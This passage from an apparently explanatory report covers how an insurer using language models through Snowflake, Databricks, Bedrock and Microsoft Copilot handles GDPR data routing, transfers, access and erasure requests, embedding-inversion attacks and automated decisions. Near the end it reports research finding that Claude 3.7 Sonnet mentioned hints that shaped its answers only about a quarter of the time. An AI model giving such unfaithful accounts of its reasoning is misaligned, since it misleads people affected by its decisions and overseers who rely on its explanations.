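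The partner setting also affects more than tables. If the insurer connects Google Drive, Microsoft 365 or Slack to Genie One, Databricks' assistant for business users, the assistant can send content from those services to a model. When a claims handler asks a question, the assistant could then send the model a colleague's message about Ms Weber that nobody stored in Databricks, provided the handler has permission to see it.

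### Agreements the customer does not see

Model vendors and data platforms have commercial agreements with each other. Snowflake (2024) announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in November 2024, starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Snowflake customers on AWS. Snowflake promised access to Claude models within its "security and governance perimeters". An insurer is not a party to such an agreement and cannot enforce it. The June launch also showed that a vendor can attach new retention terms to its next model, regardless of what the platform's customers expect from earlier models.

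The insurer can enforce its own contract with the platform. Under Article 28(4) of the GDPR, a processor remains fully liable to the controller if its subprocessor fails to meet its data protection duties. If AWS kept a letter longer than the contract allows, the insurer could hold the platform responsible without suing AWS.

That right is only useful if the contract is specific. For each model, the platform should state in writing which cloud account receives the requests, which retention mode applies, and whether the platform has a ZDR exemption and when it expires. It should also promise notice before any of this changes. Until Snowflake answers, the insurer can leave Fable off its model allowlist, and Snowflake will block any request to Fable before the letters leave the platform.

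## Where is the data processed, and which governments can reach it?

A contract can name every company that handles Ms Weber's letters without saying which countries the letters pass through. The insurer has to ask where the letters are stored. If the answer is Frankfurt, it still has to ask where inference runs and which countries' laws bind the companies that operate the computers.

Suppose the insurer first signed up with Snowflake in May 2026, chose Amazon's Frankfurt region and kept the default setting for cross-region inference. Its tables, search index and chat history are stored in Frankfurt. But when a claims handler asks about the burst pipe, Snowflake may send the prompt to any region it supports, including one in Virginia. According to Snowflake's *Cross-region inference*, the prompt and output are in that region only during processing and are not stored there. Even so, if the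 prompt goes to Virginia, a machine in the United States holds Ms Weber's address and information about her son's asthma in readable form for a few seconds, and the GDPR counts that as a transfer of personal data to a third country.

Snowflake and AWS are American companies, so US authorities can give them orders about data in Germany even if inference stays in Frankfurt.

### Region settings on Snowflake, Databricks and Bedrock

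Snowflake controls routing with one parameter, `CORTEX_ENABLED_CROSS_REGION`, which takes four kinds of value:

- `ANY_REGION` allows processing in any supported region of any cloud provider.
- `AWS_GLOBAL` and its equivalents allow any region of one provider.
- `AWS_EU` and its equivalents allow one provider's regions in one part of the world.
- `DISABLED` keeps requests in the account's home region.

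Snowflake's default is `ANY_REGION` for accounts in organisations that joined after 9 March 2026. Other commercial accounts in supported regions inherit a value for their own cloud and part of the world, such as `AZURE_EU`. A comment in Snowflake's architecture guide gives the default as `DISABLED`, which doesn't match either group. An administrator can check the current value with a single command, and Snowflake advises customers with data residency requirements to set it explicitly.

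The parameter applies to the whole account, so the insurer would need separate accounts to let its programmers use any region while keeping the claim letters in Europe. It also can't tell from its bill where a request was processed, because Snowflake charges every request to the home region and adds no fee for moving data. `DISABLED` is the strictest choice, but it limits the insurer to models deployed in Frankfurt, and Snowflake recommends it for work that doesn't need frontier models. If the insurer wants Claude, `AWS_EU` is more realistic.

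Databricks divides the world into "Geos", such as Europe, the Americas and India. If a feature is available in a workspace's Geo, it processes data there. If not, an administrator can turn on cross-Geo processing for the workspace. In May 2026, Databricks listed all but one of its AI features as available in the European Geo without cross-Geo processing, although some individual models still required it. The exception, model fine-tuning, was not available in Europe at all. In Australia, customers who wanted to pay for models by the token had to allow processing elsewhere.

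A Geo is much larger than a country. Databricks can keep traffic for some features inside the United Kingdom for workspaces there, but it doesn't offer this for Germany. An insurer that has promised policyholders that their data will be processed in Germany therefore can't rely on the Geo setting alone.

Both platforms also promise not to store data outside the home region or Geo, wherever they route a request. That promise is hard to reconcile with models that require retention. When a Bedrock request crosses regions, AWS stores any retained prompt and output in the region that processed it. If Snowflake sent one of Ms Weber's letters from Frankfurt to Claude Fable 5.2 in Virginia, AWS would keep a copy there for up to 30 days. Snowflake's promise could still hold if Snowflake has an exemption from retention, or if the promise covers only Snowflake's own systems. The insurer should ask Snowflake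 which applies.

Bedrock's retention setting is also regional, so a ban on retention in Frankfurt does not cover a developer who calls the Irish region directly.

### Regions sold by the model vendors

OpenAI has offered data residency in Europe since February 2025. An API customer can create a project in the European region, and OpenAI then processes eligible requests there without storing them. At launch, data residency for ChatGPT Enterprise covered only storage, so a company could keep its conversations in Europe while the model ran elsewhere.

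Anthropic introduced a regional setting for inference on its own API in February 2026. Customers could choose worldwide processing or pay 10% more for processing in the United States. A European company that wanted Claude to run in Europe had to buy it through a cloud provider. Google commits to keeping processing in a region if the customer's software calls a regional web address and uses a model on Google's list. It makes no such commitment for its global address. New models are sometimes available at the global address first, so a developer who wants the latest one may have to give up regional processing.

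All three companies often add regions and models. The insurer should check the exact model and feature it plans to use, and ask separately about storage and inference.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the EU Data Boundary

The insurer's staff may also use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel and Outlook. If the handler pastes the summary of Ms Weber's letters into Word and asks Copilot to draft a reply, the data takes a new route, with its own settings.

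Microsoft's main regional promise is the EU Data Boundary, a contractual commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Microsoft introduced the boundary in stages between 2023 and 2025 and publishes a list of exceptions. It added Anthropic's models to that list on 7 January 2026 and a group of Copilot features on 3 April.

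In January, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor. Customers no longer had to accept Anthropic's own terms to use Claude in Copilot, but the processing took place outside the boundary, so Microsoft left Claude off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, warned that Anthropic's processing might break some companies' data sovereignty rules. It added that customers who switched Claude off would lose the Claude-based agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and that Microsoft had no equivalents.

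In spring Microsoft also introduced "flex routing", which lets Copilot's inference with other models move outside the boundary to the United States, Canada or Australia when demand is high. Demand probably peaks in office hours, when the claims handlers are at work. Stored content stays in Europe, apart from limited pseudonymised data. Flex routing is on by default for organisations that joined after 25 March 2026. itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA* reproduces a notice that Microsoft would turn it on for existing customers from 17 April. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* adds that it may be off for large businesses, schools and public bodies. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare* (2026) criticised the sudden rollout, because European organisations rely on the boundary to meet their legal duties.

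Microsoft then introduced a separate setting for Claude inside the Office apps. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* dates the change to 4 May. Microsoft turned the setting on by default for European organisations that had joined since 25 March and told older customers to check their notices. The default applied first to Excel and PowerPoint, with Word planned for the summer, and the data was processed outside the boundary. On 30 April, Microsoft (2026) had told European administrators that Claude in Word would be off by default, but that notice referred to a different setting. An administrator who had read only the April notice could have believed Claude was off while Excel was sending it spreadsheets.

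OpenAI's models had always run in Copilot on Microsoft's infrastructure. In July, Microsoft began to offer some of them on computers that OpenAI operates. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the option was off on 9 July and on from 24 July unless an administrator chose "No users". Jain (2026), in *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor*, found a second notice in which the option stayed off until an administrator enabled it, and attributes the difference to Microsoft sending different notices to different customer groups. Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile*, reports that the OpenAI-hosted models went live for eligible commercial customers on 24 July.

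These models, unlike Claude at the time, were inside the EU Data Boundary, with some exceptions. According to Jain, Microsoft's commitments to process data in a single country did not cover the models, so an insurer that had bought processing in Germany could have its prompts sent to another European country.

Lamanna (2026), who runs Microsoft's Copilot business, announced on 5 November in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would process Claude's requests inside the boundary by the end of the year. Lamanna described the setting as off by default in the EU. But Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported on 14 November that Microsoft would change this on 9 December, switching Claude on for all users wherever the administrator had made no choice. Organisations that had allowed Claude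 only in the Office apps will also move to "All users", according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026). Where an administrator has explicitly chosen "No users", that setting will stay in force.

| From (2026) | Setting | Default for EU organisations | Where inference runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Claude across Copilot | Off | Outside the boundary |
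| 17 April | Flex routing | On, with possible exceptions for large businesses, schools and public bodies | US, Canada or Australia at peak demand |
| 4 May | Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, Word later | On for newer organisations; others depend on their notice | Outside the boundary |
| 24 July | Models operated by OpenAI | On or off, depending on the notice | Inside the boundary, with exceptions |
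| 9 December | Claude across Copilot | On, unless an administrator has chosen "No users" or particular users and groups | Inside the boundary |

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have their own setting, which remains off. According to Topedia Blog, Anthropic stores the data for these models, and Microsoft's customer agreement and data processing agreement do not cover it. Granting an employee's request for the strongest Claude model in Copilot would therefore put the insurer's data outside both the boundary and those agreements.

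The UK is in neither the EU nor EFTA, and British organisations get the new default without the same protection. Constantin (2026) reported the change in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*.

It is also unclear whether flex routing will apply to Claude once Claude is inside the boundary, since Lamanna does not mention flex routing. An insurer that wants inference to stay in Europe should switch flex routing off and choose a value for each AI provider, even if it agrees with the current default, because the defaults have changed several times in a year. The insurer should also check its settings after each notice, because the December change keeps "No users" and any selection of specific users or groups but overrides the choice to allow only Office apps.

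### When may personal data leave the EU?

Chapter V of the GDPR allows transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area only on certain grounds. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies can then send data there as freely as within Europe.

Without such a decision, most companies use standard contractual clauses, a text issued by the Commission in which the recipient promises European levels of protection. These clauses don't bind foreign governments, so the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the sender must also check whether the recipient's national law would defeat them, and add safeguards if it would. Encryption is the usual safeguard, but it does little to protect data during inference, because a language model needs Ms Weber's letters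 in readable form. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board considered a cloud provider that needs readable data, in a country whose authorities have excessive powers of access. The Board could not think of any technical measure that would solve the problem.

The legal ground for a transfer can therefore depend on where the prompt is sent. Flex routing might send a prompt to the United States or Canada, which have adequacy decisions for certain organisations, or to Australia, which has none. Snowflake's `ANY_REGION` setting creates the same problem with more countries. The insurer needs a legal ground for transfers to every country the setting permits, even if most prompts never go there.

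For the United States, adequacy depends on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023. An American company joins by publicly committing to privacy principles that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The framework also lets Europeans complain about US surveillance to the Data Protection Review Court. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026. The insurer would have to check that each American company in its chain has joined.

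The Court of Justice struck down both predecessors, Safe Harbour in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both rulings to US surveillance that failed European standards for privacy and redress. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the third framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected the whole claim on 3 September 2025. It found that the review court's judges had sufficient safeguards and that review after the fact was enough for bulk collection.

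Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists the case as C-703/25 P. ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026) reported in July that Microsoft had joined the case on the Commission's side. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

The appeal may not settle whether the framework is valid. Because Latombe sued directly instead of going through a national court, he had to show that the decision affected him personally (EU Law Analysis, 2025). The General Court ruled on the merits without deciding that question, according to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*. If the Court of Justice decided that he had no right to sue, it could dismiss the case without ruling on US surveillance, and someone else could bring a new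 challenge.

The General Court also judged the framework by the facts of 2023. An important fact changed on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may remove an FTC commissioner without cause. noyb is the campaign group of Max Schrems, whose cases brought down the two earlier frameworks. Its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that the ruling destroys the current framework, because EU treaty law requires independent oversight and the Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. The article adds that the review court exists only under an executive order, which a president can change at any time.

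US and European Commission officials disagree with noyb. According to Duball, Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Commerce Department, sees no practical effect from the ruling because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access, and did not affect other transfer tools. The European Data Protection Board was worried enough to ask the Commission for a review in July. Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge in August.

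noyb's point about independence is a serious one, but the framework remains in force and the insurer may rely on it. It would be prudent to have standard clauses signed as well, as many vendors' agreements already provide. How much they would help depends on why the framework fell. If a court objected only to the FTC, the clauses could take over, because European regulators and courts oversee them. If it objected to US surveillance, the same objection would apply to data sent under the clauses, and only keeping inference in Europe would clearly remove the transfer.

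### How US orders reach data in Frankfurt

Transfer law governs what the insurer sends abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. Congress passed the Act after Microsoft refused to give investigators emails stored in Ireland. Investigators still need the proper legal order, which for the content of communications normally means a judge's warrant.

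If a US court ordered AWS to produce one of the insurer's files from Frankfurt, AWS could face conflicting duties. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, AWS could hand over personal data in response only if the order rested on an international agreement or the transfer had another basis in the GDPR. The CLOUD Act has a procedure for challenging orders that conflict with foreign law, but it covers only countries that have an agreement with the US, such as the UK and Australia. AWS could still ask the court to take European law into account, but the court might not withdraw the order.

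Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025. He told senators he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without the French authorities' agreement. He added that this had never happened and that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded. His testimony is good evidence that a European data centre and a European subsidiary do not put data beyond US law, though it does not show that American investigators regularly read European companies' files.

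The insurer's exposure depends mostly on what the American companies store. An American company already stored the letters before anyone connected a language model to them. If the insurer adds Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, an order can reach little new data, whereas Fable 5.2 adds a copy that AWS keeps for 30 days. If an insurer instead keeps its letters on its own servers and sends only prompts to an American provider, the retained prompts may be the only copy that provider has.

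Limiting retention does not rule out government access, because US surveillance law has also allowed intelligence agencies to make providers collect communications in transit, which would not require a stored copy. Customer-managed keys do not prevent access either while the provider's systems are allowed to decrypt the data.

European governments have similar powers. German prosecutors can obtain evidence from a company in Germany under German law. Under the EU's e-evidence regulation, which applies from August 2026, authorities in one member state can order a provider in another to produce data, wherever the provider stores it.

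### What sovereign clouds and European models change

A "sovereign cloud" is meant to reduce a foreign government's power over the service, but providers use the term for different arrangements. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, is separate from Amazon's other regions and run by staff who live in the EU. This makes accidental transfers and remote access from the United States much less likely. Amazon still owns it, so a US court could decide that the parent company controls the data.

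In France, local companies operate some of the American technology. S3NS, controlled by the defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. France's SecNumCloud certification limits how much of a provider non-European companies may own. This structure gives the American supplier a much stronger argument that it has no control over customers' files. The operator still depends on the supplier for updates, and a faulty or malicious update could create the access that the ownership rules were meant to prevent.

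This separation leaves customers with fewer models to choose from. In June 2026 Microsoft did not offer Claude in government or sovereign clouds, and Jain reports the same for the models that OpenAI operates. Hosting also doesn't guarantee that a model will stay available. Anthropic had Fable 5 withdrawn in June, citing a US export-control directive, and a European operator that licensed an American model could lose access if its supplier received a similar order.

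Choosing a European model helps only if a European company also runs it. Mistral is French, but when Snowflake runs one of its models in Frankfurt, the operators are Snowflake and AWS, and the CLOUD Act applies to both. Likewise, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Snowflake's hardware doesn't send the letters to China. If the insurer buys directly from Mistral, it should still check whether the subprocessors include an American cloud provider and whether Mistral's US business could bring the company under American jurisdiction.

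The insurer could go further and run an open model on its own computers in Germany. Inference would then involve no transfer and no outside operator, though the insurer would have to buy the hardware, secure it and perhaps accept weaker answers. It could also use this model only for files with health details and send ordinary property claims to Claude in Amazon's European regions, provided its software can tell the two apart. Such software would be likely to misroute a file like Ms Weber's, which is a claim about a ceiling with one sentence about asthma.

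## How can a company answer access, correction and erasure requests?

Ms Weber has the same rights over her letters wherever the insurer has sent them. If she asks what the insurer holds about her, it has to search every place where its use of the language model has left a copy. The European Union's GDPR (2016) sets out her rights in Articles 15 to 22:

- Access. She can get a copy of her data and learn why the insurer uses it, who has received it and how long the insurer will keep it.
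- Correction. She can have inaccurate data put right and incomplete data completed.
- Erasure. She can have data deleted on certain grounds, for example that the insurer no longer needs it or has processed it unlawfully.
- Restriction. While the insurer checks a dispute about accuracy, it may store the data but mostly not use it.
- Portability. She can take the data she supplied to another company in machine-readable form. This covers her letters but not the model's summary of them.
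- Objection. She can object to processing based on legitimate interests. The insurer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims.
- Automated decisions. She can refuse to be subject to a decision that software alone takes, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on her.

The insurer must respond without undue delay and within one month of receiving the request. If requests are complex or numerous, it can take up to two more months, but it must explain the delay to her within the first month. It can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who she is. It normally can't charge her, and it can refuse a request only if it can show that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The maximum fine for violating these rights is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

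Ms Weber doesn't need to give a reason for an access request. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a patient could demand his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. The Digital Omnibus proposal would limit this freedom. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, a company could refuse an abusive request or charge for it, and would have to establish the abuse only to a "reasonable level". EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that people use access requests to uncover unlawful processing and discrimination.

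None of this is law yet. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position. White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

Article 28 of the GDPR obliges the data platform, Snowflake, to help the insurer answer requests, and Snowflake must impose the same duty on AWS. The GDPR sets no deadline for this help, but the insurer has only one month to answer. If Snowflake needs three weeks to get an answer from AWS, the insurer has about one week left. The contract should therefore set a response time, such as five working days.

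### One request, seven stores

Suppose the claims handler asked about the burst pipe on 1 December 2026, using Claude Fable 5.2 through Snowflake. On 8 December the insurer receives Ms Weber's request for a copy of her data, so it must answer by 8 January 2027, or by 8 March if it can justify the extension. After reading the copy, she asks for erasure on 11 January, and the insurer must answer by 11 February.

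| Store | How the insurer finds her data | Who can delete it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source table | Policy or claim number | Insurer | Immediate, but by default Snowflake can recover the rows for about eight days |
| Search index | Reference numbers of her letters | Insurer, by removing the letters from the data behind the index | Until the next update, about a day in Snowflake's example |
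| Prompt log | Text search by someone with permission to read full entries | An administrator with the deletion role | As soon as the administrator acts |
| Saved conversation | Text search of the handlers' conversations | Insurer, one conversation at a time | Immediate if the insurer acts; otherwise 180 days by default |
| Agent memory | Check of what each user has saved | The user who saved it | As soon as the user deletes it |
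| Output copied into a file | Claim number, then a search of emails and documents | Insurer's staff | Depends on how far the copies have spread |
| Vendor log, here held by AWS | Request to AWS through Snowflake | AWS | Up to 30 days |

Finding Ms Weber's data is often harder than deleting it. A search for "Weber" finds the handler's question but misses misspellings of her name and a retrieved passage that says only "the mould has made my son's asthma worse". Her letter may also be in a conversation about someone else, because the software can retrieve it when it searches for another customer's burst pipe. If the insurer's software records the reference number of every passage it adds to a prompt, staff can search for her four letters by number. Without that record, they have to read through likely conversations.

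Whoever answers Ms Weber also needs permission to read the full text of the prompt log, at least temporarily. Snowflake keeps a separate history of the database queries its assistant wrote. A query for claims that mention asthma and were made by someone named Weber would be there, so the insurer should search that history too.

The 180-day default for saved conversations is much longer than either deadline. If nobody deleted it sooner, the conversation of 1 December would remain until 30 May 2027. Even with a shorter setting, the insurer has to delete Ms Weber's conversations individually if they won't expire in time. Google Cloud also uses 180 days for its data-analysis assistant but counts them from the last activity, so a conversation that a handler keeps reopening may never expire. If a customer deletes one of Google's data agents, Google keeps the agent's data for another 30 days.

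Agent memory is the easiest store to overlook. Snowflake's assistant for business users, CoWork, lets them save preferences for later conversations. The feature is meant for instructions such as "I prefer concise answers", but a handler could ask the assistant to remember that Ms Weber is best reached after her son's hospital appointments. Turning memory off affects only the user who does so, and doesn't delete what is already saved. An insurer that can't search these memories centrally has to ask each handler who worked on the claim to check theirs.

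The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a person must receive a faithful reproduction of their data, and whole documents only where they need them to exercise their rights. Ms Weber is therefore not entitled to seven copies of the same letter. Once the insurer has supplied her letters, its reply can omit identical passages held in the index. The reply must include the summary, the handler's question and any saved memory about her, because these contain new information. If the prompt also contained another customer's letter, the insurer should black that out. In another 2023 ruling, the Court held that people can normally insist on the names of recipients, so the reply should name Snowflake and AWS if she asks who received her data.

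### Thirty days, one month and two years

AWS should have deleted its copy of the 1 December prompt by 31 December, eight days before the insurer has to answer the access request. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidelines on access, companies should answer sooner if the data would disappear before the deadline, so the insurer shouldn't simply wait for the deletion. If the insurer has its own prompt log, it can give Ms Weber the same text from that log and tell her that AWS holds a temporary copy. Otherwise it needs to ask AWS for its copy immediately.

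Expiry solves most of the erasure problem, but not always before the deadline. If a request arrives on 1 February 2027, the insurer must respond by 1 March, but a copy that AWS made on the day of the request could last until 3 March. The one-month deadline is also only an outer limit for responding, and the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay". The insurer should ask AWS to delete the copy early and record AWS's answer. It should also stop sending her letters to Fable, because each new question could create another 30-day copy.

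A vendor can keep content for a safety investigation much longer, up to two years on Anthropic's own service. Article 17 exempts data that a company needs for legal claims or to comply with EU or member-state law, but it has no specific exemption for safety investigations. The exemption for legal duties doesn't cover duties under US law.

If Anthropic is a processor, the insurer must handle the request and instruct Anthropic to delete the content. Anthropic could argue that an exemption applies, or that it still needs the data and Ms Weber has no ground for erasure. If Anthropic is a controller relying on legitimate interests, she can object directly, and Anthropic must show that its reasons override hers. A suspected cyberattack might be a compelling reason, but a false alarm about a burst pipe would not. She has a stronger argument for erasing the information about her son's asthma. If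 no exception for health data covers the investigation, keeping that information is unlawful, which is a ground for erasure.

While the dispute continues, the insurer should tell Ms Weber that a copy of her data remains, who holds it and why, and when she can expect it to be deleted.

### What the insurer may keep

The insurer will probably refuse to erase the letters themselves. Germany's Commercial Code generally requires businesses to keep commercial letters for six years, and the insurer may need them if Ms Weber disputes the settlement. But the exemptions apply only as far as the processing is necessary. The Code doesn't require the insurer to keep an embedding of a letter, a handler's conversation about it or a note in an assistant's memory. The insurer can delete these and move the letters to an archive that few people can open.

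Staff first have to exclude the letters from the table behind the index, or from the query that feeds the index. If they delete only the index entries, the next update will create them again. They then have to confirm that a search no longer finds the letters. The insurer must also tell Snowflake and AWS what it has erased, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In its reply to Ms Weber, the insurer has to explain what it is keeping and why, and tell her that she can complain to the regulator or go to court.

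Regulators have given companies little guidance on how to answer access, correction and erasure requests when they use language models. The German authorities' 2025 guidance on retrieval is the most useful for the insurer, because it extends these rights to the search database. Data protection authorities across Europe chose erasure as the subject of their joint enforcement action for 2025. The law firm CMS points out that the duty to erase falls on controllers, so the insurer can't refer Ms Weber to Snowflake.

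### Why the embeddings have to go too

Experiments since 2023 show that it is unsafe for a company to delete a letter's text, keep its embedding and consider the letter erased. A company might do this because nobody can read a letter by looking at the numbers in its embedding, and keeping those numbers lets its search statistics still work.

The best-known method, vec2text, uses two models. The first guesses a text from its embedding. The second revises the guess repeatedly, each time using the difference between the guess's embedding and the original one. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested this on hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted invented names. They cut each note to 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. The method recovered 89% of the full names and reproduced 26% of the notes exactly. *Rethinking the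 Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated some of the original tests and got similar scores with a version that revises each guess only once.

Later attacks needed less preparation. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) worked without sending any queries to the victim's embedding model, and recovered 98% of ages and 99% of sexes from hospital notes. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoided training a separate model for each type of embedding. Its software has a language model propose text one word at a time and keeps the wordings whose embeddings are closest to the target. The attack took about 30 seconds per email on a single graphics processor.

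They tested it on the openings of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. For every embedding model they tried, more than 80% of the reconstructions leaked something about the original. The leaks were less serious than that figure suggests, because GPT-4 judged only whether a reconstruction revealed "any information", and many of the results were garbled. Still, the reconstruction of a message about printing a picture of St. Lucie County mentioned the place, the printing and the picture. A garbled version of Ms Weber's letter could likewise reveal her son's asthma.

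The newest results cover commercial embedding models. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapts vec2text to models from OpenAI and Mistral and tests it on 800 English texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces.

| | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base, an older open model |
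|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health texts were questions people had asked chatbots, not patient records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. Each figure comes from a single training run. Training for each commercial model took about 60 hours on five graphics processors, which a determined thief could afford.

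The insurer's letters would probably be harder to recover word for word because they are in German and a single Snowflake embedding can represent up to about 385 words, many times more than in these tests. According to the survey of these methods in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), an attacker also needs access to the embedding model or a set of texts paired with their embeddings. This requirement offers little protection when anyone can buy access to the model.

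Adding random noise to stored embeddings makes vec2text perform badly and does little harm to search. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model to remove the noise before reconstructing the text. Its reconstructions scored about 154% higher than vec2text's on the same kind of noisy embeddings, using a standard measure of matching word sequences. Because vec2text's scores were low, the new method may still fail to recover most texts, but a company can't treat adding noise as equivalent to deletion.

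Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the same access controls and retention periods as the text they came from. Snowflake's search service stores the text beside the embedding, so a thief wouldn't need to reconstruct the text, and removing a letter from the index should remove both. The reconstruction experiments matter more if the insurer exports embeddings to another database, because it could then easily delete the text but forget to delete the exported embeddings.

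### When the record is right and the model is wrong

Suppose the summary states that Ms Weber never sent the plumber's invoice, although she enclosed it with her third letter. The letters are accurate, so the source table needs no correction. But the false sentence is now in her claim file and is itself personal data, so Article 16 entitles her to have it corrected.

If she asks for restriction, the insurer has to stop relying on the sentence while it checks. It then corrects the claim file, tells anyone who received the summary, such as an outside loss adjuster, and reconsiders any decision that depended on it. Asking the model again is not enough, because it may repeat the mistake or make a different one. If the search missed the invoice because it was a scanned image, the insurer needs to fix that too, or the next handler will get the same answer.

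An uncorrected summary can also carry its error into later answers. If the search index includes claim files, the next search about Ms Weber may return the sentence about the missing invoice, and the model will treat it as evidence. Saved conversations and agent memory can pass on the error in the same way. If the insurer needs to keep the original output to prove what the handler saw, it should mark it as wrong and exclude it from searches. Correcting something false that a model learned in training is a separate, harder problem.

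### Automated decisions and the duty to explain

So far Claude has only summarised the letters, and the handler has decided the claim. Suppose the insurer now asks Claude to recommend whether to pay. Article 22 applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing", and it may still apply if a handler only clicks the final button.

The Court of Justice made that assumption risky in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and sold the scores to banks, which made the lending decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Court treated the score as an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. The insurer, unlike SCHUFA, would both produce the recommendation and act on it. But if its handlers spent a minute on each file and followed 98 of every 100 recommendations,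 it would struggle to show that the handlers were making the decisions.

Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a decision relies on a contract or consent, Ms Weber must be able to give her view, contest the result and have a person intervene. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act also lets insurers automate decisions that grant a customer's request, so Claude could approve her claim more easily than reject it. A rejection based partly on her son's asthma would be very hard to justify, because the GDPR restricts automated decisions based on health data more strictly.

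The Commission wants to relax Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the changes to this article.

If Article 22 applies, Ms Weber can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained what that means in February 2025, in a case where an operator refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed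 the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the controller believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

The insurer might try to meet this duty by asking Claude why it recommended rejection. Claude would probably give a clear answer, for example that the file contained no invoice. But that answer is also generated text, and it may not describe what produced the recommendation. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when hints had influenced the answers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, it mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision fails the Court's test, because it doesn't describe the principles "actually applied". It could also lead Ms Weber to challenge the wrong point.

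The insurer can better follow the Court's suggestion about different data by running the same file again with the invoice added and nothing else changed. If the recommendation changes from rejection to payment in 19 of 20 runs, the insurer has good evidence that the missing invoice mattered. It should also remove the mention of asthma and check that the result stays the same. The insurer needs the original prompt and the same version of the model for these tests, so it has to keep the prompt for as long as she can contest the decision. The tests also send her letters to the model again, and with Fable each run could create another copy that is kept for 30 days.

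A simpler design would limit what the model decides. Claude could extract a few facts from the letters, such as the date of the damage and whether there is an invoice, and ordinary software could apply the insurer's written rules to them. The insurer could then show Ms Weber the facts and the rule, and she could point out that her invoice was enclosed with the third letter.

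## What if personal data is in the model's weights?

Even if the insurer deletes every letter, log and index entry about Ms Weber, traces of her may survive in a model that somebody has trained on her data. The claims tool does not create this problem as long as nobody trains a model on its prompts. But training could still reach her data in two ways:

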